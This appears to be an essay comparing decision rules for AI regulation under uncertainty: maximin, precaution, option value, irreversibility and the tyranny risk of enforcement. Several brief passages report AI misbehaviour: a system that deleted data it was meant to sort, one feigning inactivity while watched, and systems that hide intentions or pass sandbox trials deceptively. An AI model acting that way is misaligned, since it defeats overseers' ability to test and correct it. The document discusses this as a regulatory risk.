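Economists have long objected that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein thinks this is mistaken under pure Knightian uncertainty, because risk aversion presupposes probabilities that the chooser doesn't have. He also discusses the objection that Gardiner's conditions make maximin trivial, since a government that can remove a possible catastrophe while giving up almost nothing hardly needs a special principle to justify doing so. Real precautions rarely require giving up so little, and Sunstein expects that removing the worst-case scenarios of AI would also remove extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also imagines a society that faces many catastrophes of unknown probability as well as lesser disasters that are up to 90 per cent likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything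 on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the lesser disasters.

Sunstein would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much a government gives up by avoiding it. Governments can often answer both questions roughly, even without probabilities. In the invented example, extinction is only 5 points worse than tyranny, so the answers do not favour maximin. When the worst outcomes are about equally bad, Sunstein is open to the opposite rule, maximax, under which a government picks the option with the best possible outcome. Here that option is no treaty, because its best outcome is a loss of 0, compared with 10 under a treaty. But if the regime could at worst become a corrupt bureaucracy, with a loss of 30, the gap between the worst cases would be 70 points and the case for maximin would be much stronger.

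Sunstein also distinguishes pure uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which people know only a range for the probability. Sometimes the range is enough to make a decision. If experts agreed that the chance of fatal AI was between 20 and 60 per cent, the government in the example should sign the treaty, because the whole range is above the threshold of 14.25 per cent. A range of 1 to 60 per cent would not settle the question, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold. Sunstein believes that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, but suspects that AI may be a case of it.

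One way to handle pure uncertainty is to treat every outcome as equally likely, but Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary. The example supports him, because the better choice depends on how the analyst divides up the situations. With three equally likely situations, the expected loss is about 38 with the treaty and 33 without it, so going without the treaty is better. If the analyst splits fatal AI into two situations, such as a system that escapes control and a system that helps terrorists kill everyone, there are four equally likely situations. The expected loss is then about 31 with the treaty and 50 without it, so the treaty is better, even though the analyst has no new evidence.

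Despite these doubts, Sunstein ends up favoring precaution. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, where waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and if people take too many precautions, "so be it". This is much harder to accept if excessive precautions might produce a tyranny than if they only waste money. Sunstein himself lists precautions that create their own uncertain risks among the serious problems for maximin.

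The law professor Matthew Tokson defends maximin for AI with fewer reservations. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) responds to the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, who hold that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restricting people's freedom. Tokson argues that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without precise probabilities. By his account, most AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. He concludes that a maximin strategy is better than waiting, and supports basic safety requirements for developers of frontier models, such as those in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed.

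Tokson also argues that we have some basis for estimating the probability of extinction. An analyst can estimate the probabilities that someone builds AI with superhuman general abilities, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it then wipes people out, and multiply the three. Earlier breakthroughs, existing cases of misbehaving AI and the extinctions that humans have caused provide some evidence. But the better these estimates are, the less reason there is to use maximin, which ignores them. With invented estimates of 70, 40 and 50 per cent, the product is 14 per cent, just under the threshold in the example, so a small increase in any of the three would reverse the decision.

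Tokson concedes that regulation might be unjustified if its uncertain harm to innovation outweighed the uncertain harms of AI. Maximin, the rule he names, does not allow that comparison, so his position is closer to a cautious cost–benefit analysis. His argument works best for the kind of law he supports. A requirement to test frontier models has no obvious path to tyranny or mass death, so it nearly meets Gardiner's conditions, while an indefinite worldwide ban does not come close to meeting them.

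### Which catastrophes should count?

Because maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, anyone can change its recommendation by imagining a worse outcome. The philosopher Neil Manson raised a similar problem for the precautionary principle in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that he objects to a version he calls the "catastrophe principle", in which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution.

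His objection resembles a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in the Christian God because any chance of avoiding eternal suffering outweighs the burdens of believing. The reply is that God might instead reward people who follow the evidence and punish those who believe out of self-interest. Likewise, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, so the catastrophe principle supports taking the precaution and avoiding it equally.

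Steve Clarke (2005), in *Future technologies, dystopic futures and the precautionary principle*, applied this objection to proposals to halt or restrict research on AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He agreed with Sunstein that strong versions of the principle give contradictory advice. For example, they support banning superintelligence because it might kill everyone, but also building it as fast as possible because it might be the only way to stop some future plague. Clarke found that weaker versions appear too weak to support significant restrictions.

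Gardiner's fourth condition, that outcomes must be realistic, offers a way out of Clarke's dilemma. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version of the principle that applies only where there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" for the catastrophe. There is no such mechanism by which a god would punish people for signing treaties, so governments can disregard that possibility.

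It is hard to decide how much evidence a mechanism needs. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the standard is too high, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the standard should fall as the stakes rise, because the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatened the human species. By this reasoning, critics who dismiss the danger carry a much heavier burden of proof than those who want it investigated.

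Price argues persuasively about which dangers deserve attention. However, a worldwide tyranny would also harm billions of people, so by his principle the bar for taking that danger seriously is also very low. If no one may accept more than a one in ten million chance of catastrophe, a strict treaty and unrestricted development could both be unacceptable.

The mechanisms that could lead to fatal AI or global tyranny have each been partly observed, but both also depend on projection. Tokson mentions an AI system that was trained to sort data quickly and deleted it all instead, and another that learned to pretend it was inactive while researchers were watching. Nobody has yet observed a system powerful enough to defeat every human attempt to stop it. Governments have often used surveillance and emergency powers to keep themselves in office, but the step from an inspectorate that monitors computer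 chips to a world regime that nobody can remove is a projection. Enforcement might also start a war. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and a similar attack on a secret data centre in a nuclear-armed state could escalate.

All three pass a modest test of plausibility, but none would pass if someone had to have seen the whole sequence happen. A standard that admits fatal AI but excludes tyranny, or the reverse, would probably have to be chosen for that purpose. The test is more useful for comparing treaties. A one-year suspension with inspectors at the largest AI centres would not give anyone the means to rule the world, but an indefinite ban that required monitoring every powerful chip might.

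### Putting numbers on both catastrophes

Phillips-Robins thinks any plausibility test depends on probabilities. A 0.01 per cent risk of an accident might be acceptable at a nuclear power plant, while even a 0.001 per cent risk of a leak might be too high at a laboratory that handles new pathogens. Regulators need probabilities to set these thresholds, and once they have them, they might as well use them in a full benefit–cost analysis. He drafted guidance that would require American agencies to do this even for threats of human extinction.

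He also denies that Knightian uncertainty matters to policymakers. Someone invited to a restaurant during a pandemic has to accept or decline, and either choice reflects some judgement about the danger. Governments are in the same position, since doing nothing is also a choice. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices that imply probabilities, but that doesn't mean they know the odds. Sunstein also borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it would be strange to act on the answer.

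Phillips-Robins is right that a decision commits a government to something. In the invented example, a government that rejects the treaty is acting as if the chance of fatal AI were below 14.25 per cent, and it is worth asking its ministers whether they believe that. As Sunstein rightly argues, asking them will not produce evidence. But even if they have no idea, they can still see from the number what they are betting on.

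Phillips-Robins does not fully trust the numbers either. Many dangers have "fat tails", meaning that extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. If American share prices followed a bell curve, the largest monthly rise between 1871 and 2021 would have been about 16 per cent, but it was 50.3 per cent. With fat tails, an expected loss can depend almost entirely on events that nobody has seen. A related problem is fanaticism, where a tiny probability of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and if extinction is bad enough, even that chance would justify banning them. Phillips-Robins therefore asks for a convincing argument in words whenever the result depends on a very small probability of a very large loss.

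Fanaticism works differently when both options risk catastrophe. Suppose the government in the example counts all the people who would never be born, decides that extinction is a thousand times worse than it first thought, and raises its loss to 100,000. If the other losses stay the same, the treaty is better as soon as the chance of fatal AI exceeds about 0.014 per cent. But a permanent tyranny would also harm countless future lives. If its loss rises to 95,000, the threshold goes back up to about 4.76 per cent. The treaty's ordinary cost then hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on which catastrophe is more likely.

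A cautious government might give extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out how to do this without going all the way to maximin. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) describes a student choosing between two careers. Success as a musician is worth 10 to her and has a 10 per cent chance, while success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99 per cent chance. Failure in either is worth nothing. The expected values are 1 for music and 0.99 for law, so music is narrowly better. A cautious student might instead weight success by the square of its probability, which makes music worth only 0.1 and law 0.98. Buchak considers both attitudes reasonable because they are different ways of trading safety against a chance of something better.

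*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that people who choose for others without knowing those others' attitudes to risk should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. It concludes that, in climate policy, governments should accept large costs to reduce even a fairly small chance of disaster. It also finds that this kind of risk avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown probabilities.

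Applying the cautious student's weights to the original example lowers the threshold for signing the treaty from 14.25 to about 9.6 per cent. The treaty's costs still count, which is an advantage over maximin. But when both catastrophes are a thousand times larger, the same weights lower the threshold only from 4.76 to 4.75 per cent. Extra caution increases the weight of both catastrophes by nearly the same proportion, so it barely affects the choice between them.

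### One launch or all of them

Even a government with good probability estimates has to decide which choices to evaluate together. Vredenburgh raises this problem in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on an article by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They describe four ways humanity could survive powerful AI: technical obstacles stop anyone from building it, people ban it, its goals are compatible with human survival, or people keep it reliably under control.

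Vredenburgh doubts that applying the precautionary principle would lead to a ban. Each new system may be only slightly more advanced than the last and add so little risk that the principle permits it when considered alone, even if the combined risk from all the systems is large enough to forbid them. If each launch had a 0.3 per cent chance of causing extinction (an invented figure), sixty launches would have a combined chance of about 16.5 per cent. A government would allow every launch if it considered them one at a time, but might sign a treaty to prevent them if it considered all sixty together. The precautionary principle doesn't specify which approach is correct. Vredenburgh expects politicians to consider each system separately, based on their record on climate change.

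This is a good argument for making some decisions by treaty, since negotiators can set a limit for a whole series of systems. It also applies to the treaty's enforcement. Each new power for an inspectorate may add very little to the chance of tyranny, but twenty such powers could add a lot. Anyone who judges launches by their combined risk should judge these powers the same way.

Vredenburgh also questions the hope that a serious accident would persuade governments to act in time. She uses a distinction between decisive risks, which lead to a sudden catastrophe, and accumulative risks, which gradually weaken society until a shock brings it down. Before the financial crisis, banks reduced their reserves for years without visible trouble, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. AI could weaken political and economic systems in the same way, with no warning accident before the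 collapse. She suggests testing how well such systems would withstand shocks, as central banks now do with commercial banks. A regulator that deliberately left rules loose in the hope of a useful accident would also be using the victims as a means to an end.

### Could safety work make the eventual failure larger?

So far the question has been whether limits on AI have catastrophic side effects. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne ask whether safety work itself has them. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for some chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

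Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety work raises the expected power of AI at the first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, safety work is harmful. Cappelen and colleagues call this conclusion highly implausible and offer the argument partly as a puzzle, but they find it surprisingly hard to refute.

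An optimist would reject the first premise, arguing that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Preventing every disaster requires great precision, whereas power alone is enough to cause one. And even if safety and danger were evenly matched, a temporary lapse could be catastrophic. They think measures to limit the damage after a failure would face the same problems. An optimist could also reply that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative to rely on.

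The argument can count against safety work even if its first premise is uncertain. Suppose that safety work has a probability s of preventing failure altogether, but makes any failure that still occurs k times worse. It reduces the expected loss only if s > 1 − 1/k. The chance of complete prevention must therefore exceed 50 per cent if a later failure would be twice as bad, and 90 per cent if it would be ten times as bad. Cappelen and colleagues estimate neither s nor k, and k may not be very large. If an early failure could already kill everyone, a later one could hardly be ten times worse. They accept that the argument stops applying if there is a maximum level of damage and AI has reached it.

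Some international limits resemble the chalk more than others. A compute threshold keeps the climber near the ground if it holds, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their argument. Safety standards that allow ever more powerful systems are closer to chalk, as is a pause during which chips and algorithms keep improving, if developers build a much more powerful system as soon as it ends. The argument therefore supports limits that last, which are also the most likely to need a permanent enforcement regime. The fourth premise covers everything people expect to go wrong, so anyone who uses it to defend a lasting ban has to include the chance that the regime becomes a tyranny.

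## Whether irreversibility favours restraint or openness

A permanent ban on AI would be a terrible mistake if AI could be made safe, and so would an irreversible launch if it could not. Many supporters of restraint think a mistaken launch is more likely to be permanent than a mistaken ban. Governments can lift an unnecessary pause, and developers can carry on from where they stopped. After a disastrous launch there may be no way back, just as nobody can recall a published model from every computer that holds a copy. On this view, a government that can't tell whether AI is safe should choose restraint.

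This asymmetry argument does not depend on a high probability of doom or an unusual dislike of risk, so it can appeal to people who reject maximin. But it works only if the pause is temporary and people learn something during it.

### Option value

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that currently costs too much to mine, in order to have the chance to mine it if the cost falls. Likewise, a regulator facing an uncertain and irreversible harm can pay for precautions now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

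The theory dates from 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published similar results. Suppose a company wants to build on wild land. Building would destroy the land for good, but if the company preserves it now, it can still build next year. An analyst who compares only the expected benefits of building and preserving will recommend building too often, because people may learn next year that the land was worth more than they thought. This is true even if the decision-maker is indifferent to risk.

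In its simple form, the result assumes that building is irreversible, that preserving can be reversed, and that useful information will arrive whether or not anyone builds. These assumptions are reasonable for wild land, but people dispute all of them for AI.

American environmental law has a procedural version of the idea. Federal agencies must disclose "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and Sunstein reports that courts require the analysis before an agency makes those commitments. The agency may still go ahead, but it must know beforehand which alternatives it would close off.

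### A two-period example

Suppose a government can permit an AI system now, or wait for one period, find out whether the system is safe, and then decide. The numbers here are invented. A safe system is worth 100, a harmful one is worth −300, and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Permitting it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Since this is positive, a government that could not wait would permit the system.

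If the government waits, it will permit the system only if the system proves safe. The benefits then arrive one period late, which reduces their value by 10 per cent. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 90 = 72, so waiting is better by 52. The whole advantage comes from learning. If the government waited, learned nothing and then permitted the system anyway, the expected value would be 0.9 × 20 = 18, slightly less than the 20 from permitting it at once.

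Let q be the probability that restraint becomes permanent, so that nobody ever gets the system even if it is safe. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) × 72, which exceeds 20 only if q is below about 72 per cent.

If the loss from a harmful system is 50 instead of 300, permitting the system now is worth 70, while waiting is still worth 72 at best. Waiting is then better only if q is below about 3 per cent. The smaller loss could apply to a product that its maker can withdraw once people notice the damage.

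Each of the last three rows in the next table relaxes one assumption and keeps the others. In the final row, waiting reveals that a harmful system is harmful only some of the time, but it never makes a safe system look harmful.

| | Harm of 300 | Harm of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of permitting now | 20 | 70 |
| Value of waiting, then permitting only if safe | 72 | 72 |
| Waiting wins if the chance of permanent restraint is below | 72% | 3% |
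| Waiting wins if delay destroys less than this share of the benefits | 75% | 12.5% |
| Waiting wins if the chance of exposing a harmful system is above | 4% | 78% |

Irreversibility therefore supports restraint strongly when the possible harm is very large, but hardly at all when it is modest. The example also assumes that permanent restraint only forgoes the benefits, and so has a value of zero. If it also brought a tyranny valued at −300, waiting would be the better choice in the larger-harm case only if q were below about 14 per cent.

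### When restraint is hard to undo

Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays oil drilling in Alaska for five years, nobody can use that oil during those years. Option value concerns only whether people will still be able to choose differently later.

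He also describes a kind of irreversible loss in which people lose something qualitatively different from anything that might replace it. His main example is an extinct species. He insists only that people consider what is distinctive about such a loss. He does not think that what is lost has infinite value, and he derives no particular policy from the idea.

Whichever AI policy governments choose, it could lead to irreplaceable losses. Someone who dies of a disease during a pause never receives the cure, and curing a different patient later does not make up for that. The 10 per cent discount in the example obscures this loss because it treats a death as a delay. Human extinction would also be an irreplaceable loss, and a vastly larger one. Sunstein has warned that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem.

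In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. Governments might legislate for this openly, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could satisfy them. They might also repeatedly extend a temporary pause, much as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a complete phase-out.

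Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default. Before lifting it, officials would want proof that the next systems were safe, but nobody knows how to prove this about a system that might hide its intentions. Like Bostrom, he warns that AI could leap ahead when a pause ends. A longer pause would lead to a bigger leap, which would give officials more reason to extend it again. He also expects extra time to become less useful for safety research as a pause goes on, while the losses from delay grow. After centuries, people might come to see technological standstill as natural.

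The agency in charge would have its own reasons to keep the restrictions. Its budget and staff would depend on them. It would also be blamed if it lifted a limit and disaster followed, whereas nobody could identify the patients who died because it kept a limit too long.

Barnett's critics doubted that a pause would last this long. He had argued that an indefinite pause would probably need a world government with intrusive surveillance powers, and one critic replied that states would give up the pause rather than accept such a government. Barnett answered that this is still a reason not to advocate an indefinite pause, either because it would fail or because succeeding would do too much harm. His answer seems right, but it is not a reason to oppose a short pause, about which he was undecided.

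Another critic argued that governments need to build a way to stop AI development before they know whether they will use it, because they could not build one during an emergency. This is an option-value argument for preparing to pause. Inspectors, chip records and agreed procedures would be worth having even if no pause followed, though they would also make it easier to start a pause that never ends.

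The same critic wanted permanent rules that would allow only systems shown to be safe, just as a ban on nuclear tests can still allow laboratory research. Such restraint would still bring some benefits. If those benefits were worth 20 in the example, waiting would be at least as good as permitting a system with a possible harm of 300, however likely the restraint was to become permanent.

Barnett's range of 10 to 50 per cent only roughly matches the q of the example, because it includes restrictions that last for decades and then end, and because he did not assume that a pause had already begun. If his range is used anyway, someone who accepts it should wait if the possible harm is 300, because the whole range is below 72 per cent, and should not wait if the harm is 50, because the whole range is above 3 per cent. If permanent restraint also brings a tyranny, the limit of 14 per cent falls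 inside his range. Barnett finds the arguments for an AI catastrophe unconvincing so far, and he agrees that a global police state would be better than a catastrophe that was clearly imminent. His disagreement with supporters of a pause is therefore at least as much about the danger of AI as about how long pauses last.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, industries that have switched will want to go back, but some will be unable to. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because people can do more harm with a more capable tool.

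An industry should switch to a new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss depends on how likely a disaster is in the near future, how likely the industry is to be unable to switch back, and how much it would lose if it couldn't. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely. In one illustration, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, the average wait is 20 years. On these assumptions, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40.

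Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that half the industries could not switch back, and that annual damages would be one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. On the best path, the new one reaches every industry after about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and after almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. With the same figures, their switching condition implies that the first industries should adopt the new technology after about 18 years in the slower case and about 9 in the faster one. The more promising technology should therefore start spreading earlier but finish later.

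When the possible damages from a new technology are large, faster growth favours slower adoption, because it increases both those damages and the value of the distant future. A delay of a few years loses little compared with that future, while an irreversible disaster could cause great losses. But where an industry's damages are smaller than the output it gets from the technology, faster growth favours quicker adoption.

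Firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt a new technology too quickly, and industries may adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until a set date while letting others adopt it.

All this relies on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that a disaster becomes apparent on the same schedule however many industries use the technology. In their model, a society that adopts nothing therefore learns as fast as one that adopts everything. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk.

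In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harmful technology's harms in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. The effect of learning on first-period adoption then depends on whether adoption is reversible and on whether the government is "optimistic", meaning it would have adopted AI without learning, or "pessimistic", meaning it would not.

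| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Suppose that harmful AI does damage worth five times its benefits, and that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. A government that could learn nothing would permit AI everywhere if the chance of harm were below 20 per cent and nowhere if it were higher. With learning by doing and reversible adoption, Gans's payoffs imply that it should permit AI everywhere up to a 32 per cent chance of harm. (The formula in his January 2024 draft gives 46 per cent because of a sign error.) If adoption is irreversible, the government should reduce first-period adoption from the whole economy to about 73 per cent of it when it puts the chance of harm at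 15 per cent, but raise adoption from nothing to about 47 per cent when it puts the chance at 21 per cent.

Gans is persuasive about harms that depend on how people respond to AI. A laboratory test might show that students cheat with a chatbot, but not how schools and students will adapt over several years. He is writing about harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern a more general AI than today's. Even for ordinary harms, learning by doing can be slow. An article in Business and Finance gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented both leaded petrol and Freon. Governments banned them only after leaded petrol had poisoned people and Freon had damaged the ozone layer.

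*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues for advance precautions against extinction risks because societies can't learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, rather than because the risks are uncertain. Fishermen who share a lake, by contrast, can watch the catch shrink and agree to fish less. Wiener thinks societies also neglect extinction risks because people have no examples to remember, because their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, and because the threat of punishment afterwards is a weak deterrent. As a result, experts tend to worry about these risks more than the public does, while the public often worries more than experts about familiar risks.

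This is a strong answer to Gans where AI might be fatal, but it does not show that waiting would teach anything. If people can't learn from a catastrophe, they have to learn in some other way, such as by studying weaker systems or working out how to detect deception. The same applies to a permanent tyranny, because no one can learn from experience that it is permanent in time to prevent it. If these methods failed, a pause in the example would be worth 18, and the government would do better to permit the system at once. If the government put the chance of the larger harm above 25 per cent, permitting the system would have a negative expected value, and it should refuse for as long as it believed that. This would be a ban without an end date, and the case for it would not depend on option value.

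When the possible harm is 300, even a 4 per cent chance of exposing a harmful system justifies waiting, provided the pause is certain to end. If the pause might become permanent, that chance must be higher. A 50 per cent chance justifies waiting if the risk of permanent restraint is below 56 per cent, but a 10 per cent chance does so only if that risk is below 15 per cent. A pause without a serious research programme is therefore much harder to defend against Barnett's objection.

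Controlled testing is a compromise between waiting and general use. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator decide whether to release an algorithm at once or require a trial in a sandbox. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the algorithm to the public or must withdraw it. A trial could reveal harms that laboratory tests would miss, without exposing everyone to them. However, a system that behaves well only while people are watching would pass, and the sandbox might not contain a very capable system.

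The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can easily change a technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His remedy was trial and error in small steps, with flexible designs and many separate decision-makers, so that mistakes do little damage. This approach suits software that firms can replace one office at a time better than it suits a single system that could overpower its makers.

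The dilemma applies to AI treaties too. Nobody can know all the effects of an inspectorate until it has operated for some years, and by then governments may rely on its data and companies may have built their businesses around its rules. Trial and error would mean starting with a short agreement that covers few developers.

### Publishing model weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible step in AI. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can correct the model, refuse certain users or switch it off. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, and the developer cannot delete it. People can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* contrasts models with public weights, which spread cheaply, with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure.

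Other steps are easier to reverse than publishing a model's weights. A developer can delete a model it has trained but not shared, although its staff will remember how they trained it. It can withdraw a service, although customers who rely on it will object. Theft of the weights is as irreversible as publication, so a company that wants to be able to delete or withdraw a model later also has to keep its weights secure.

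The asymmetry argument works well here because waiting sacrifices relatively little. A developer can offer a model through its own servers for a year, which provides many of the benefits and some of Gans's learning by doing, and then publish the weights if all goes well. That year would not show what people could do with a modified copy, but testers could learn some of this by trying to remove the safeguards themselves. Governments could also borrow from American environmental law and require developers to disclose the results before publishing the weights.

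Publishing a model makes its benefits permanent as well as its risks. No company or government can take a published model away from the hospitals, researchers or political dissidents who use it. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power could therefore see permanence as an advantage, and a long ban on publication might let a few companies become too powerful to challenge. The danger seems to outweigh this consideration if a model could help someone start a pandemic. Delaying publication offers little protection, however, when models of about the same capability are already in circulation.

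One developer's decision to publish a model is irreversible for everybody, because copies cross borders. If ten laboratories have similar models and nine withhold theirs, the tenth can still override that choice by publishing. This makes publication a better subject for an international rule than most uses of AI, which countries can permit or forbid separately.

### Keeping restraint reversible

Negotiators can try to lower the chance that a temporary limit becomes permanent, most simply by setting an expiry date, after which the limit lapses unless governments act. An expiry date also forces governments to reconsider outdated rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that innovation can blur the legal concepts on which regulation depends. For example, a compute threshold may become a poor measure of danger once developers can get the same capability from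 less computing power.

An expiry date can come too early, because negotiators have to choose it before they know how long the research will take. In the example with a harm of 300, a limit is worth 72 if it lasts long enough to show whether the system is safe, but only 18 if it ends too early and the system launches anyway. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the date comes too early, the limit is worth 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 72 = 50.4. An open-ended limit is better only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 30 per cent. A leap in AI after the limit lapsed would make an early end more dangerous than the example assumes.

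Renewal votes let governments extend a limit if they still need it. If renewal requires unanimity, one state that expects to win a race can end the agreement, while under a simple majority, states that are behind in AI can keep renewing it to hold back the leaders. A vote can also remove the expiry date altogether, so a renewal clause does not guarantee another chance to reconsider. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which most of them considered a success.

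Evidence-based triggers tie the limit to what people have learned instead of to a date. An agreement might lift a compute threshold when developers can reliably detect deception in their systems, or tighten it when testers find a dangerous new ability. In principle this fits option value best, because the limit would end once people had the information they were waiting for. But nobody knows which tests would show that a superintelligence was safe. A standard that is too demanding would amount to a permanent ban, as Barnett fears, and a deceptive system could meet one that is too easy. Developers would also have an interest in easy tests, while inspectors would have an interest in hard ones if their agency were to close once developers passed.

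Negotiators could combine a trigger with an expiry date, so that the limit lapses if they have not agreed on a test by then. But opponents of the limit could then end it by blocking agreement on the test. If the limit instead stayed in force until negotiators agreed, supporters of a permanent ban could block agreement to keep it in place.

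## How AI agreements could concentrate power

Critics of international AI limits argue that a well-meant ban could lead to tyranny. The ban would need enforcement, because a company or state that secretly broke it could gain an enormous advantage. Enforcers would need monitoring to find violations and force to stop them. Whoever controlled both would have power over everyone else, and might abuse it or refuse to give it up. An expiry date would not prevent this if the enforcers could ignore it.

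Each step is plausible, but a lasting tyranny requires all of them. Suppose a ban has a 30 per cent chance of leading to intrusive worldwide powers, those powers have a 30 per cent chance of falling to people who abuse them, and the abusers have a 30 per cent chance of staying in power for good. With these invented numbers, the chance of a lasting tyranny is 2.7 per cent. Halving any one of the chances halves the total, so a treaty's designers can greatly reduce the risk just by limiting the powers they grant at the start.

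### How much surveillance a ban might need

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law or solve coordination problems with one another, and a few people are willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether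 the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

His main illustration is a world of "easy nukes", in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. In the imagined world, a government that learned of the method might start by closing physics departments. Once the secret was out, it would have to confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and pay informers. The more common the ingredients of a dangerous technology are, the more people a government has to watch.

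Bostrom argues that a general defence against black balls would require two new capacities. Preventive policing would let states stop almost any individual from preparing an act of mass destruction. Global governance would compel every state to take part, including any that refused to monitor its citizens on privacy grounds. To show how far the policing could go, he imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear around the neck. AI would interpret the recordings and alert officials to anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output.

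He acknowledges that despots could use the same system against rebels, and he calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" even if its builders never intend that use. He also warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, people might never get the chance to try anything better. He does not judge whether the protection is worth these dangers, but he suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might carry less risk of tyranny than a hurried one begun in a crisis. That seems a good reason to design AI inspections before a serious accident, while governments still have time to debate the limits on inspectors' powers.

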